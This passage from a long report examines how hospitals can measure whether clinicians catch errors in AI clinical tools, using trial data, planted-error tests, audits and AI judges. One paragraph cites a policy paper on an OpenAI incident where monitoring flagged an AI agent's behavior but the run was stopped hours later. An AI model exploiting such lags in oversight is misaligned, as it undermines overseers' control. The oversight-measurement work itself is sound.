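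At first, clinicians rarely acted on the red alerts. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same share as in the group that couldn't see the alerts. After Penda fixed technical problems and began coaching clinicians, the share fell to 20% in the group with the tool. But this measure counts a justified refusal as a failure, so the drop shows that clinicians complied more often, but not whether they got better at judging the advice.

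Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no data on this question. Patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere if raters considered their medicines inappropriate (7.9%) than if raters considered them appropriate (12.3%). Someone who receives an unnecessary antibiotic may go home satisfied, so this outcome can miss the harm from wrong treatment or even make it look like a success.

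OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### A randomized trial with patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial designed to measure the second version's effect on patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the system between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned care at a higher level, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis. Experts who did not know which group a patient was in decided which cases counted as failures.

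Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction probably changed because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while Pipeline contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics that mostly contributed AI patients, the raw failure rate would be higher in the AI group even if the tool had no effect.

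The adjusted estimate corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Too few patients died or were hospitalized (14 in the AI group and 17 in the control group) to show whether the tool affected these outcomes. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, detecting modest effects on such outcomes might take more than 100,000 patients. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, notes there that many conditions in primary care get better by themselves, which leaves less room for better decisions to change outcomes.

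The trial also shows why better notes are weak evidence of better treatment. Expert reviewers were more likely to rate the recorded treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had the tool (odds ratio 1.71). But among patients with a fever, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. That comparison included only 315 patients, so a real improvement could have gone undetected.

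Of the three Penda studies, this one comes closest to measuring harm prevented. But like any trial that randomizes who sees the advice, it estimates the effect of the tool, not the effect of the clinicians' overrides.

### Following bad advice or refusing good advice

The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 AI outputs that had triggered red alerts. It rated 918 of them (about 92%) safe and appropriate, either definitely or mostly, but judged only 284 of the clinicians' decisions to follow or refuse the advice (28.4%) justified. Agweyu and colleagues published a flow diagram that connects the two judgments:

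| Panel's rating of the advice | Fully followed | Partly followed | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate (918) | 180 | 532 | 206 |
| Neutral (40) | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate (42) | 9 | 16 | 17 |
| All advice (1,000) | 195 | 573 | 232 |
| Decisions judged justified (284) | 180 | 86 | 18 |

Clinicians refused good advice or used only part of it 738 times, a far larger problem than the 25 times they followed unsafe advice fully or partly. The panel called 716 decisions unjustified. At most 82 of these concerned neutral or unsafe advice, and the clinician had fully followed the tool's recommendation in only 15. The rest, at least 619, were refusals or partial uses of advice that the panel considered safe.

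Clinicians were also poor at telling safe advice from unsafe. They refused 40% of the unsafe outputs and 22% of the safe ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.5, similar to that of the endoscopists in the Barrett's esophagus study. If partly following the advice also counts as an override, d′ falls to about zero, because clinicians fully followed 21% of the unsafe outputs and 20% of the safe ones. Both estimates are rough because only 42 outputs were unsafe.

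Clinicians refused about 12 safe outputs for every unsafe one. Neutral advice aside, these refusals would reduce harm overall only if following unsafe advice were more than about 12 times as harmful as ignoring safe advice. That seems doubtful, since the tool reserves red alerts for critical concerns and ignoring a correct one could also be dangerous. But nobody scored how severe either kind of mistake was.

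The panel may have been too hard on the clinicians. Reviewers who have just rated advice as safe will probably find it hard to say that a clinician was justified in refusing it. The panel judged only 18 of the 232 refusals justified, even though it had rated the advice as neutral or unsafe in 26 of them. Partial use could also be sensible, for example when a clinician accepts a change of drug but skips a test that the patient can't afford. In the survey by Korom and colleagues, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient vomited everything. The notes in that case included the reason for refusing the advice, but in other cases they may not have.

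The sample is also limited to red alerts, so it leaves out every case in which the tool should have raised one but did not.

### Dismissed AI flags in breast screening

Breast screening offers a different kind of evidence because doctors can confirm cancer by testing the women they recall. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes results from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 54,991 women in which AI software read mammograms alongside two radiologists. When any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided together whether to recall the woman. They discussed mammograms from 5,480 women and recalled 1,348 of the women.

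| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | About 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | About 5 |
| Both radiologists, but not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | About 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | About 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | About 282 |

The last column multiplies the two percentages before it. The panel dismissed about 95% of the flags that came from the AI alone and 86% of those from a single radiologist. The women it recalled after an AI flag were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those it recalled after a radiologist's flag. For invasive cancer alone, the rates among recalled women were 13% after an AI flag and 3.07% after a radiologist's, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography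 Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

This could mean that the panel was very good at choosing which AI flags to take seriously, or that it demanded stronger evidence from the AI than from a colleague and so dismissed cancers it would have investigated if a radiologist had flagged them. The answer depends on how many of the women it did not recall had cancer. Of every 1,000 women flagged only by the AI, the panel sent 954 home without further tests. If 1% of those 954 had cancer, the panel dismissed almost as many cancers as it found. If 0.1% did, it dismissed about one and spared hundreds of women needless tests.

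When AuntMinnie reported the results, the researchers had not yet counted the interval cancers among women whose flags the panel had dismissed.

The panel also overrode the AI by recalling women whom both radiologists had flagged but the AI had not. Tests found no cancer in 97.5% of these women, so most of the overrides were wrong, but the rest had cancers that the AI had missed. Whether these overrides were worthwhile depends on how many needless recalls one earlier diagnosis justifies.

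ScreenTrustCAD measured how recall decisions changed and how often a recall led to a cancer diagnosis. It did not yet provide a catch rate for false AI flags, and finding a cancer does not by itself show that the woman avoided harm.

### Who corrected the notes?

A 2026 review of AI scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare seems to provide strong evidence that clinicians catch errors in machine-written notes. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It takes these figures from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018).

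The original study was not about language models. It covered 217 notes that physicians at two US health systems had dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software typed each note, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. The percentages are the shares of notes with at least one clinically significant error:

| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total clinically significant errors |
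|---|---|---|
| After speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

Transcriptionists removed 427 of the 447 errors that were corrected. The physicians' own review then removed about half of the remaining errors, which is useful but much less impressive than the combined figure.

An AI scribe normally sends its draft straight to the clinician. If physicians had received the unedited notes from 2016 and caught half of the clinically significant errors, about 234 would have stayed in the records. They might have caught more than half, because transcriptionists had presumably already removed the most obvious mistakes from the notes they actually reviewed. But a language model's errors may be harder to see. Speech recognition turned "serial high resolution anoscopy" into "cereal high resolution anoscopy",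 which a physician can recognize as wrong without remembering the patient. A physician can't tell from the wording alone that a fluent sentence describes a symptom the patient never mentioned.

Omissions could get past both the transcriptionist and the physician. In one case, the physician dictated a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped the abbreviation for "as needed", and neither reviewer put it back. The signed note therefore described a scheduled dose instead of an optional one.

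Delays in signing may have made such errors harder to catch. Physicians signed half of the notes more than 23 hours after the transcriptionist returned them, and the average delay was about four and a half days. By then a physician might not remember exactly what they had dictated.

Zhou and colleagues measured errors caught in routine practice, and they had an unusually good standard for comparison because they made their own transcripts of the recordings. They did not measure whether the corrections changed anyone's treatment or prevented an injury. Their definition of a clinically significant error also included mistakes that could affect billing or a lawsuit, so not all 468 errors threatened a patient's health.

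Evidence on the accuracy of scribes based on language models comes mostly from simulations and single-site evaluations. O'Kane and colleagues cite a hallucination rate of 1.47% of note sentences and an omission rate of 3.45% of transcript sentences. Reviewers considered 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or management if uncorrected. Studies of scribes in live use have mainly measured how long documentation takes and how clinicians feel about their work. These studies don't show whether clinicians correct scribes' drafts more reliably than the primary care doctors who missed two thirds of the faulty messages in a simulation.

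### Reported patient harm

Korom and colleagues also reviewed the 12 patient safety reports that staff filed during the ten-week study, seven from the group with the tool and five from the group without it. Each group included one death.

The patient who died in the AI group was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen saturation. The tool issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and a reassessment of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them. The clinician may therefore have missed good advice because of a display fault rather than rejected it. The review judged that following the alerts would probably have prevented or reduced the harm.

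The other death was of a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate. The clinician had no access to the tool, which was running in the background and raised several red alerts about the heart and lungs. The review also classed this death as potentially preventable, but nobody can know whether the clinician would have followed the advice or whether the patient would have survived.

Three reports from the AI group are closer to failures of human review. They involved a misdiagnosed peptic ulcer in a child, a drug that should not be given in early pregnancy, and an overlooked positive test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that causes stomach ulcers. In each case, the clinician made the original mistake and the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative.

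The tool's advice did not create a new risk in any of the 12 reports. But people file reports only when they suspect that something went wrong. When a clinician follows plausible but wrong advice and the patient recovers slowly, both may blame the illness and file no report.

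## How a hospital can measure its own interventions

To calculate its clinicians' catch rate, a hospital has to find the AI errors they missed as well as the ones they stopped. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that organizations should test whether human reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to judge for themselves, rather than rely on their presence. Laboratories and airports have long run tests of this kind, and hospitals can borrow much of the method.

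### A measurement plan

Suppose a hospital has an AI tool that recommends doses of an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. Its plan could have four steps:

1. Define the error. Before looking at any cases, pharmacists write down what counts as a wrong dose, for example one more than 25% above or below the hospital's protocol, given the test results available at the time. They also define missing outputs, such as no new recommendation after a patient's kidney function has dropped. Two pharmacists then rate the same 50 cases separately and revise the definition if they often disagree.
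2. Count the outputs at risk. These are all the recommendations the tool made, plus every case in which it should have made one and did not. A recommendation that the software refreshes every hour counts once unless the clinician has to decide again each time.
3. Find the errors, including those nobody caught. This takes planted errors, a second review of randomly chosen outputs, or preferably both.
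4. Follow each error to its end. Staff record whether a clinician noticed it, corrected it rightly and corrected it in time, and whether the patient then suffered harm.

The fourth step needs a timestamp for each part of the delay. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a policy paper about AI agents that do research inside AI companies, describes an incident at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company didn't stop the run for another 2.5 hours. A hospital that timed only how quickly staff open an alert would record three minutes for a similar event.

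| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Data source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | Wrong and missing outputs | All outputs at risk | Random second review | Reviewers disagree and miss errors |
| Noticing | Errors that a clinician questioned | All errors found or planted | Short interviews after planted errors | People misremember what they noticed |
| Catch rate | Errors that a clinician stopped or corrected | All errors found or planted | Planted errors, second review | Planted errors may be too easy |
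| Right correction | Errors followed by the right care | All errors found or planted | Later orders, pharmacy and nursing records | Several treatments may be acceptable |
| Timely correction | Right corrections that took effect within the intervention window | All errors found or planted | Timestamps | Someone has to estimate the window |
| False override rate | Right outputs that a clinician overrode | All right outputs reviewed | Second review, unaltered test cases | Some overrides are reasonable disagreements |
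| Actual harm | Errors followed by an injury they could have caused | All real errors found | Record review | Injuries are rare and may have other causes |

Most of the rows about errors deliberately use the same denominator, which is all errors. If clinicians catch 60 of 100 errors and fix 54 of them correctly and in time, a hospital could report a 90% success rate by dividing by the errors caught, even though clinicians fixed only 54% of all errors. The last row counts harm that occurred, not harm prevented.

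### What logs, edit counts and incident reports miss

An override log records only what clinicians did inside the software. An accepted error looks the same in the log as an accepted correct output, and an output that never appeared leaves no entry. The log also misses some corrections, such as when a doctor accepts a dose on the screen and then phones the pharmacy to change it. It can also include false corrections, as Park and colleagues found in the Korean emergency department.

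A count of edits gives changing a greeting the same weight as removing an overdose. It also includes edits that leave the error in place, which some doctors made in the experiment with AI-drafted replies. A hospital can have someone classify a random sample of edits by what they changed, but it would still have to review unedited drafts separately.

Incident reports miss much of the harm that patients suffer, whatever its cause. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department, checked whether hospitals had recorded harm that its own reviewers found among Medicare patients. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), 299 of 770 patients had experienced harm, and hospitals answered questions about 266 of the events. The hospitals had no record of 49% of these events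 in any reporting or surveillance system, and another 16% were unclear. Staff often had not considered the event to be harm.

Voluntary reports alone reveal far fewer adverse events. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a review in which voluntary reports revealed about 4% as many adverse events as a search of patient records for "triggers", clues such as an abnormal blood test. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method* estimates that France's database of spontaneous reports captured 6.1% of drug-induced kidney injuries, while assessing a specific group of patients found 75%.

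Reports of harm from AI errors are probably rarer still, because the person filing the report also has to know that an AI output contributed. As with the override rate, a drop in these reports could be a good or bad sign.

Trigger-based review is a better source for the last row of the table. A nurse searches the records for triggers, and physicians then decide whether an injury occurred. For the antibiotic tool, triggers could include a sharp rise in creatinine, a blood marker of kidney damage, or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. But even careful reviews miss events. *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?* describes a Swedish hospital where two teams reviewed the same 350 admissions by different methods. Together they identified 160 adverse events, and they had to recheck some records because one team had found events that the other had not.

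### How airports and laboratories test their staff

Planting errors avoids the problem of unknown misses, because the tester knows where each planted error is. The best-studied program is threat image projection in airports. The software inserts prerecorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether it was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again with the planted image removed. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose detection rate falls below a threshold.

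In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed almost 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose detection rate for projected threats was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Detection rates for projected threats therefore reflected a real skill but overstated it, because screeners passed 79% of the covert tests and detected a larger share of the projected threats.

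Some projected images look artificial, and screeners may learn to recognize ones they have seen before. The average detection rate at this airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had become familiar with the images. The researchers recommend replacing easy images when the average approaches 90%.

The screeners also knew that the system was testing them. Projected threats are partly meant to keep people alert, since real threats are so rare that screeners may stop expecting them. The results therefore show how well people perform under constant testing. A hospital that tests its clinicians for a month and then stops shouldn't assume that the catch rate will stay the same.

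Test results can depend heavily on whether people know they are being tested, as an experiment with clinical laboratories shows. In *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001) sent up to 42 certified US laboratories the same blood samples twice, once labeled as test samples and once disguised as patient specimens. The laboratories' results were unacceptable for 4.5% of the labeled samples and 17.7% of the disguised ones. In the first phase, seven of 22 laboratories passed the open test overall but would have failed the disguised one. Parsons and colleagues report that most of the differences were clinically insignificant.

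### Designing a planted-error test

A hospital should base its planted errors on mistakes its own AI tool has made, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. If 40% of the tool's known errors are omissions, about 40% of the planted ones should be too. A test of only tenfold overdoses would probably produce a high catch rate, but the hospital would learn little about whether clinicians catch subtler mistakes. The wording and layout must also match the tool's normal output, or clinicians will notice that the output is fake without having to find the error.

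*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested AI reviewers with planted errors, but much of the method would also work for testing human reviewers. Ghafouri copied records of AI agents completing clinical tasks correctly and introduced a single error into each copy, such as the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or a skipped blood test. If the final answer mentioned the altered value, Ghafouri changed it there too, so that an inconsistency would not reveal the error. Another 60 copies contained only harmless edits, such as an extra zero after a decimal, to check whether reviewers were reacting to the error or to any change.

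For comparison, the hospital randomly assigns other clinicians to see the same cases with the AI's correct output. If clinicians reject 80% of the planted errors and 30% of the correct versions, the errors account for 50 percentage points of the rejection rate. Without this comparison, the hospital could mistake general distrust of the AI for skill at spotting its errors. A third group could work without AI to show whether clinicians went wrong because of the AI's error or because the case was hard.

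Planted errors should also be rare. Projected threats appeared in 2.9% of the images at the airport. A hospital might choose 2%, which is still higher than the error rate of many good products. A lower rate would make the test more realistic but much longer.

Clinicians may know that testing takes place at some point during the year, but they should not be able to tell when or in which cases. Nobody who works alongside them should know either, because colleagues can give hints without meaning to. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that seeded-flaw tests plausibly overstate how often reviewers catch flaws in real work, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. Asking participants afterwards which cases they thought were planted would show whether the blinding worked.

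### How many errors to plant

For a catch rate *p* and a margin of error *d*, the number of planted errors needed for a 95% confidence interval is approximately:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

If the hospital expects a catch rate of 80% and wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, it needs about 246 planted errors (3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.0025).

This assumes that every result is independent. In practice, a careful clinician will catch most of the errors and a hurried one will miss several, so six results from one person provide less information than six from different people. The usual correction multiplies the sample by a design effect:

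design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

In this formula, *m* is the number of planted errors each clinician sees and *r* is the correlation between results from the same clinician. If each clinician sees six planted errors and *r* is 0.1, the design effect is 1.5 and the hospital needs about 369 planted errors across 62 clinicians.

If 2% of outputs contain a planted error, each clinician has to review 300 outputs to see six errors. A radiologist might do that in a few days. A doctor who receives three dose recommendations a day would need 100 working days, and the software might change in the meantime. Hospitals could pool their results to finish sooner, provided they use the same tool in much the same way.

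The 369 tests should also include many different errors. If the hospital planted only four errors and showed them repeatedly, it would have a precise estimate for those four but little idea about the rest.

If clinicians catch all 100 errors that a hospital plants, their true miss rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate they would have about a 5% chance of catching all 100. More generally, after *n* planted errors without a miss, the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. To show that clinicians miss fewer than one error in 1,000, the hospital would have to plant about 3,000 and see no misses.

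Detecting a change takes more data than measuring one rate. To have an 80% chance of noticing a drop in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, a hospital needs about 290 planted errors before the change and 290 after it, even without the correction for repeated results.

Six planted errors per person are far too few to judge individuals. At the airport, it usually took about 100 projected threats per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, and reaching that level took an average of 214 threats. With six errors per clinician and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same clinician, reliability would be only 0.4. A hospital should therefore use the results to judge its system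 of review, not to discipline individual doctors.

### Is it ethical to plant errors in live care?

A fictional gun takes up a few seconds of a screener's time, but a wrong dose in a real patient's record could injure the patient if it isn't removed as planned, or if a nurse reads it before the test ends. The patient also gets no direct benefit from this risk.

The safest option is to run the test outside live care. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate system at Johns Hopkins University where staff can try AI tools on 6,941 real patient messages without touching the live record. The team used it to explore the software and didn't measure catch rates, but a hospital could measure them by planting errors in the drafts on a similar system. It would first need to show more information about each patient, which people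 who tried the system wanted. It would also need to fix the software that removes names, which sometimes deleted drug names too and could hide a planted drug error. Clinicians would still know that they weren't answering real patients.

A second option is to add invented patients to the real workload, much as Parsons and colleagues disguised their blood samples. No real patient receives a wrong output, though some may wait slightly longer. The hospital must ensure that nobody bills for the invented patients or orders a bed for them. This seems a good compromise for scans and messages, but it works poorly on a ward, where a nurse would quickly discover that the patient does not exist.

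The most realistic option is to alter an output for a real patient and block the resulting order until the software has revealed the test and shown the correct output. The hospital would have to first test that the block works, limit the errors to decisions where a short delay is harmless, and get approval from an ethics committee. It should also tell staff about the program in advance. Otherwise, they may feel deceived when they learn of it and begin to distrust and override correct outputs.

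Supporters of planting errors in real patients' AI outputs could reply that a hospital that doesn't run such tests exposes every patient to AI errors without knowing how often its clinicians miss them. This is a strong reason to test, but it justifies altering real patients' outputs only if safer tests can't measure how often clinicians miss errors. For software that acts within seconds, such as an insulin pump, planting an error even briefly seems indefensible.

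Simulated emergencies are a better way to test clinicians with such devices. In human factors testing, evaluators watch typical users attempt safety-critical tasks, such as suspending a pump, giving the right treatment and restarting the pump later. This can reveal problems like a stop command near the bottom of a menu, and it gives realistic times for each step. But these tests are often small. If 15 nurses all stop the pump correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) recommends continuing human factors testing during the first period of clinical use, because testing before launch will miss some problems that arise only in live use.

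### Second review of a random sample

Planted errors measure how well clinicians catch known mistakes, but not how many mistakes the AI makes. Experts have to review real outputs to measure that. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of cases in which the person agreed with the AI, to detect rubber-stamping.

Suppose clinicians override 300 of 10,000 recommendations. Auditors review all 300 and judge that the AI was wrong in 120 of them. They also review a random sample of 500 of the 9,700 accepted recommendations and find ten errors, or 2%. That rate implies about 194 errors among all the accepted recommendations. The catch rate is therefore 120 ÷ (120 + 194), or 38%.

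This estimate is imprecise because it depends on only ten errors. The true error rate among accepted recommendations could be between 1% and 3.6%, which puts the catch rate between about 25% and 56%. Reviewing more accepted outputs would narrow the range. The hospital could also sample risky outputs more heavily, such as high doses for frail patients, as long as it corrects for the oversampling when calculating the total.

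Auditors should judge each output before they learn what the clinician did or what happened to the patient. They should also review cases in which the tool produced no output, because a sample of outputs excludes cases where the tool should have produced one but didn't.

The hospital also needs to test its auditors by planting errors in their sample. If they find only 70% of the planted errors, the ten errors they found among accepted recommendations probably mean there were about 14, and the estimated catch rate falls from 38% to 30%. An auditor may also stop paying attention. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) excluded one physician's reviews of AI answers after finding nearly identical explanations on 79 of 90 items. The physician had rated 87.8% of those answers unsafe, compared with 5.8% in another set.

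### Estimating the errors nobody found

If clinicians and auditors both check the same outputs, a hospital can use the overlap between the errors they find to estimate how many errors both missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate the size of animal populations. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains how epidemiologists adapted it to compare lists of patients.

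Suppose clinicians catch 60 errors, auditors find 50, and 40 of these are the same errors. Clinicians caught 40 of the auditors' 50, or 80%. If they did equally well on the errors the auditors missed, their 60 catches are 80% of the total:

estimated total = 60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75

Together, clinicians and auditors found 70 different errors and missed an estimated five. The Chapman method, a standard adjustment for small samples, gives almost the same estimate of the total.

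*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, which applied the method at a French university hospital, lists the conditions for using it. Both sources must use the same definition and cover the same closed population over the same period, and the researchers must correctly identify every match between them. So if a hospital's auditors review only a tenth of the outputs, the calculation can include only the clinicians' catches in that tenth.

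The two sources must also be independent, which is the hardest condition to meet because some errors are difficult for everyone to detect. Suppose that, besides the 75 errors in the example, the AI made 45 omissions that neither clinicians nor auditors could detect from the record. The counts would still be 60, 50 and 40, so the formula would still give a total of 75 errors and a catch rate of 80%. The true total would be 120 errors, and the true catch rate would be 50%.

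This bias also occurs in milder form whenever auditors tend to miss the same errors as clinicians. The overlap is then too large, which makes the estimated total too low and the catch rate too high. Letting auditors see the override log makes this worse, because it directs them to errors that clinicians have already caught. The bias can go the other way if auditors specialize in errors that clinicians overlook, but shared blind spots seem more likely when both groups have similar training and read the same record. It's therefore safer to treat 80% as an upper limit.

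Evidence that doesn't depend on anyone noticing the error can help. Interval cancers, later blood tests and unplanned return visits may point to errors that both groups missed.

### Can AI models do the auditing?

Expert review is slow, so many researchers now use a language model to "judge" another AI's output. In *Artificial Authority*, a judge scored summaries of patient records in 22 seconds each, compared with about ten minutes for a physician, and agreed closely with physicians' scores (0.818 on a scale where 1 is perfect). *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement between its judge and physicians in sorting answers to questions about surgery into four categories.

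Both tasks had clear criteria. Results are much less consistent when model judges have to find clinical errors. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on German hospital documents. In letters to cancer patients, the judges found between 13% and 90% of the harmful content that experts had identified, depending on the model and its instructions. The combination that found 90% also agreed least with the experts overall, probably because it raised many false alarms. The paper concludes that such judges are not a safe substitute for experts in evaluating these texts.

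Using several judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and combining the judges helped little. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), ratings from a panel of models had almost no correlation with specialists' ratings (−0.067).

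An AI judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it can see. Ghafouri gave six models 416 records with planted errors. When the models saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and distinguished faulty ones no better than chance. They did far better when they also saw the agent's actions and the data from the patient record, and they flagged under 10% of the correct records. A hospital that gives its AI auditor only the finished note or dose would therefore lose most of the auditor's potential benefit.

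Together, the models and a rule-based checker detected 97% of the planted errors. But the errors Ghafouri planted included mistakes in patient identity, doses and required blood tests, all of which the checker's rules covered. A hospital's real errors may not match the checker's rules so well. Omissions especially may remain a problem, since Ghafouri cites a study in which judges of AI-written clinical notes did little better than chance at detecting them.

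AI judges are probably most promising as a first screen. In *Judge-dependent safety gains*, the main judge flagged about 53 of 120 answers as unsafe, including all eight that most of the physicians considered unsafe, so physicians could have found those eight by reading about 53 answers instead of 120. But eight is a small number, and a judge that misses 30% of unsafe answers would still flag all eight about 6% of the time. People should therefore review a random sample of the outputs that the judge passes. If the judge and the clinical AI come from the same model family, they may share blind spots, which would make a capture-recapture estimate even more optimistic.

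### Reporting the results

DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline by Vasey and colleagues, covers small early studies in which AI advice affects real patients. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones, and 151 experts from 18 countries helped develop it. Researchers who follow it should explain how they defined and identified errors, how often errors occurred and whether anyone could correct them. They should also report how often users agreed with the AI, why users departed from its advice, and any changes to the software during the study.

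The guideline covers what to report, not how to run a study, and Vasey and colleagues warn that following it does not show that a study's methods are good. A hospital could satisfy the item on agreement by reporting that clinicians accepted 94% of recommendations, without saying how many of the accepted ones were wrong. To let others check its catch rate, the hospital would also have to publish how many errors the rate is based on, how many of those errors it planted, and how many accepted outputs its auditors reviewed.

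## What makes interventions more effective

Once a hospital has measured its catch rate, staff can try to raise it. Most proposed remedies change what clinicians see, when they see it, or which outputs they have to check. Researchers have tested several in experiments, with mixed results. A few other controls work even if nobody notices the error.

### Rating the AI's advice

Clinicians might check AI advice more carefully if they knew which advice was doubtful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues gave 72 physicians six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of the advice for each case, shown as a number and a colored traffic light. This group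 scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. In the group's earlier trial, which used a different model, flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points over all six cases. As in that trial, the score does not show how many wrong recommendations the physicians rejected, or whether the light made them doubt some right ones. The same physicians saw both the light and the accuracy figure, so the effects of the two cues can't be separated.

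According to the trial's registration, the light's color depended on three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher, and green only if it was 100%. One rater, GPT-5.1, was the same model that gave the advice. Averaging can also hide one model's low rating. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80% and the ratings are 95%, 95% and 60%, the average is 83% and the light is orange.

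A wrong rating could do harm by reassuring the physician. Suppose physicians catch 50 of 100 AI errors without a light, but with one they catch 70% of the errors marked red and only 40% of the others. If the light is red for 80 of the errors, they catch 64. If it is red for only 20, they catch 46, fewer than without the light. In this example, the light has to be red for more than a third of the errors to be useful. It would also have to be red for few correct answers, or it would cause false overrides.

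Rating may have been easier in the trial than it would be in a hospital. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's advice, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it might not have made itself. In practice it would be rating its own mistakes, and would probably be more confident in them.

Prompts can also lose their effect when hospitals use them widely. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* describes prompts in patient records, though these prompts were unrelated to AI errors. In a pilot at two clinics, they improved adherence to a guideline for older adults with diabetes by about 5 percentage points, but the full trial found no effect.

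### Explanations that clinicians can check

An explanation might help clinicians catch errors by showing them where to look for the evidence. Han, Ouyang and colleagues tested this with 56 medical students, residents and attending physicians in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026). Each participant judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lung, and the AI's recommendation was wrong for six of them. Half of the participants could open a card that named the region to check and the features to look for, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung. The card gave no diagnosis or confidence score.

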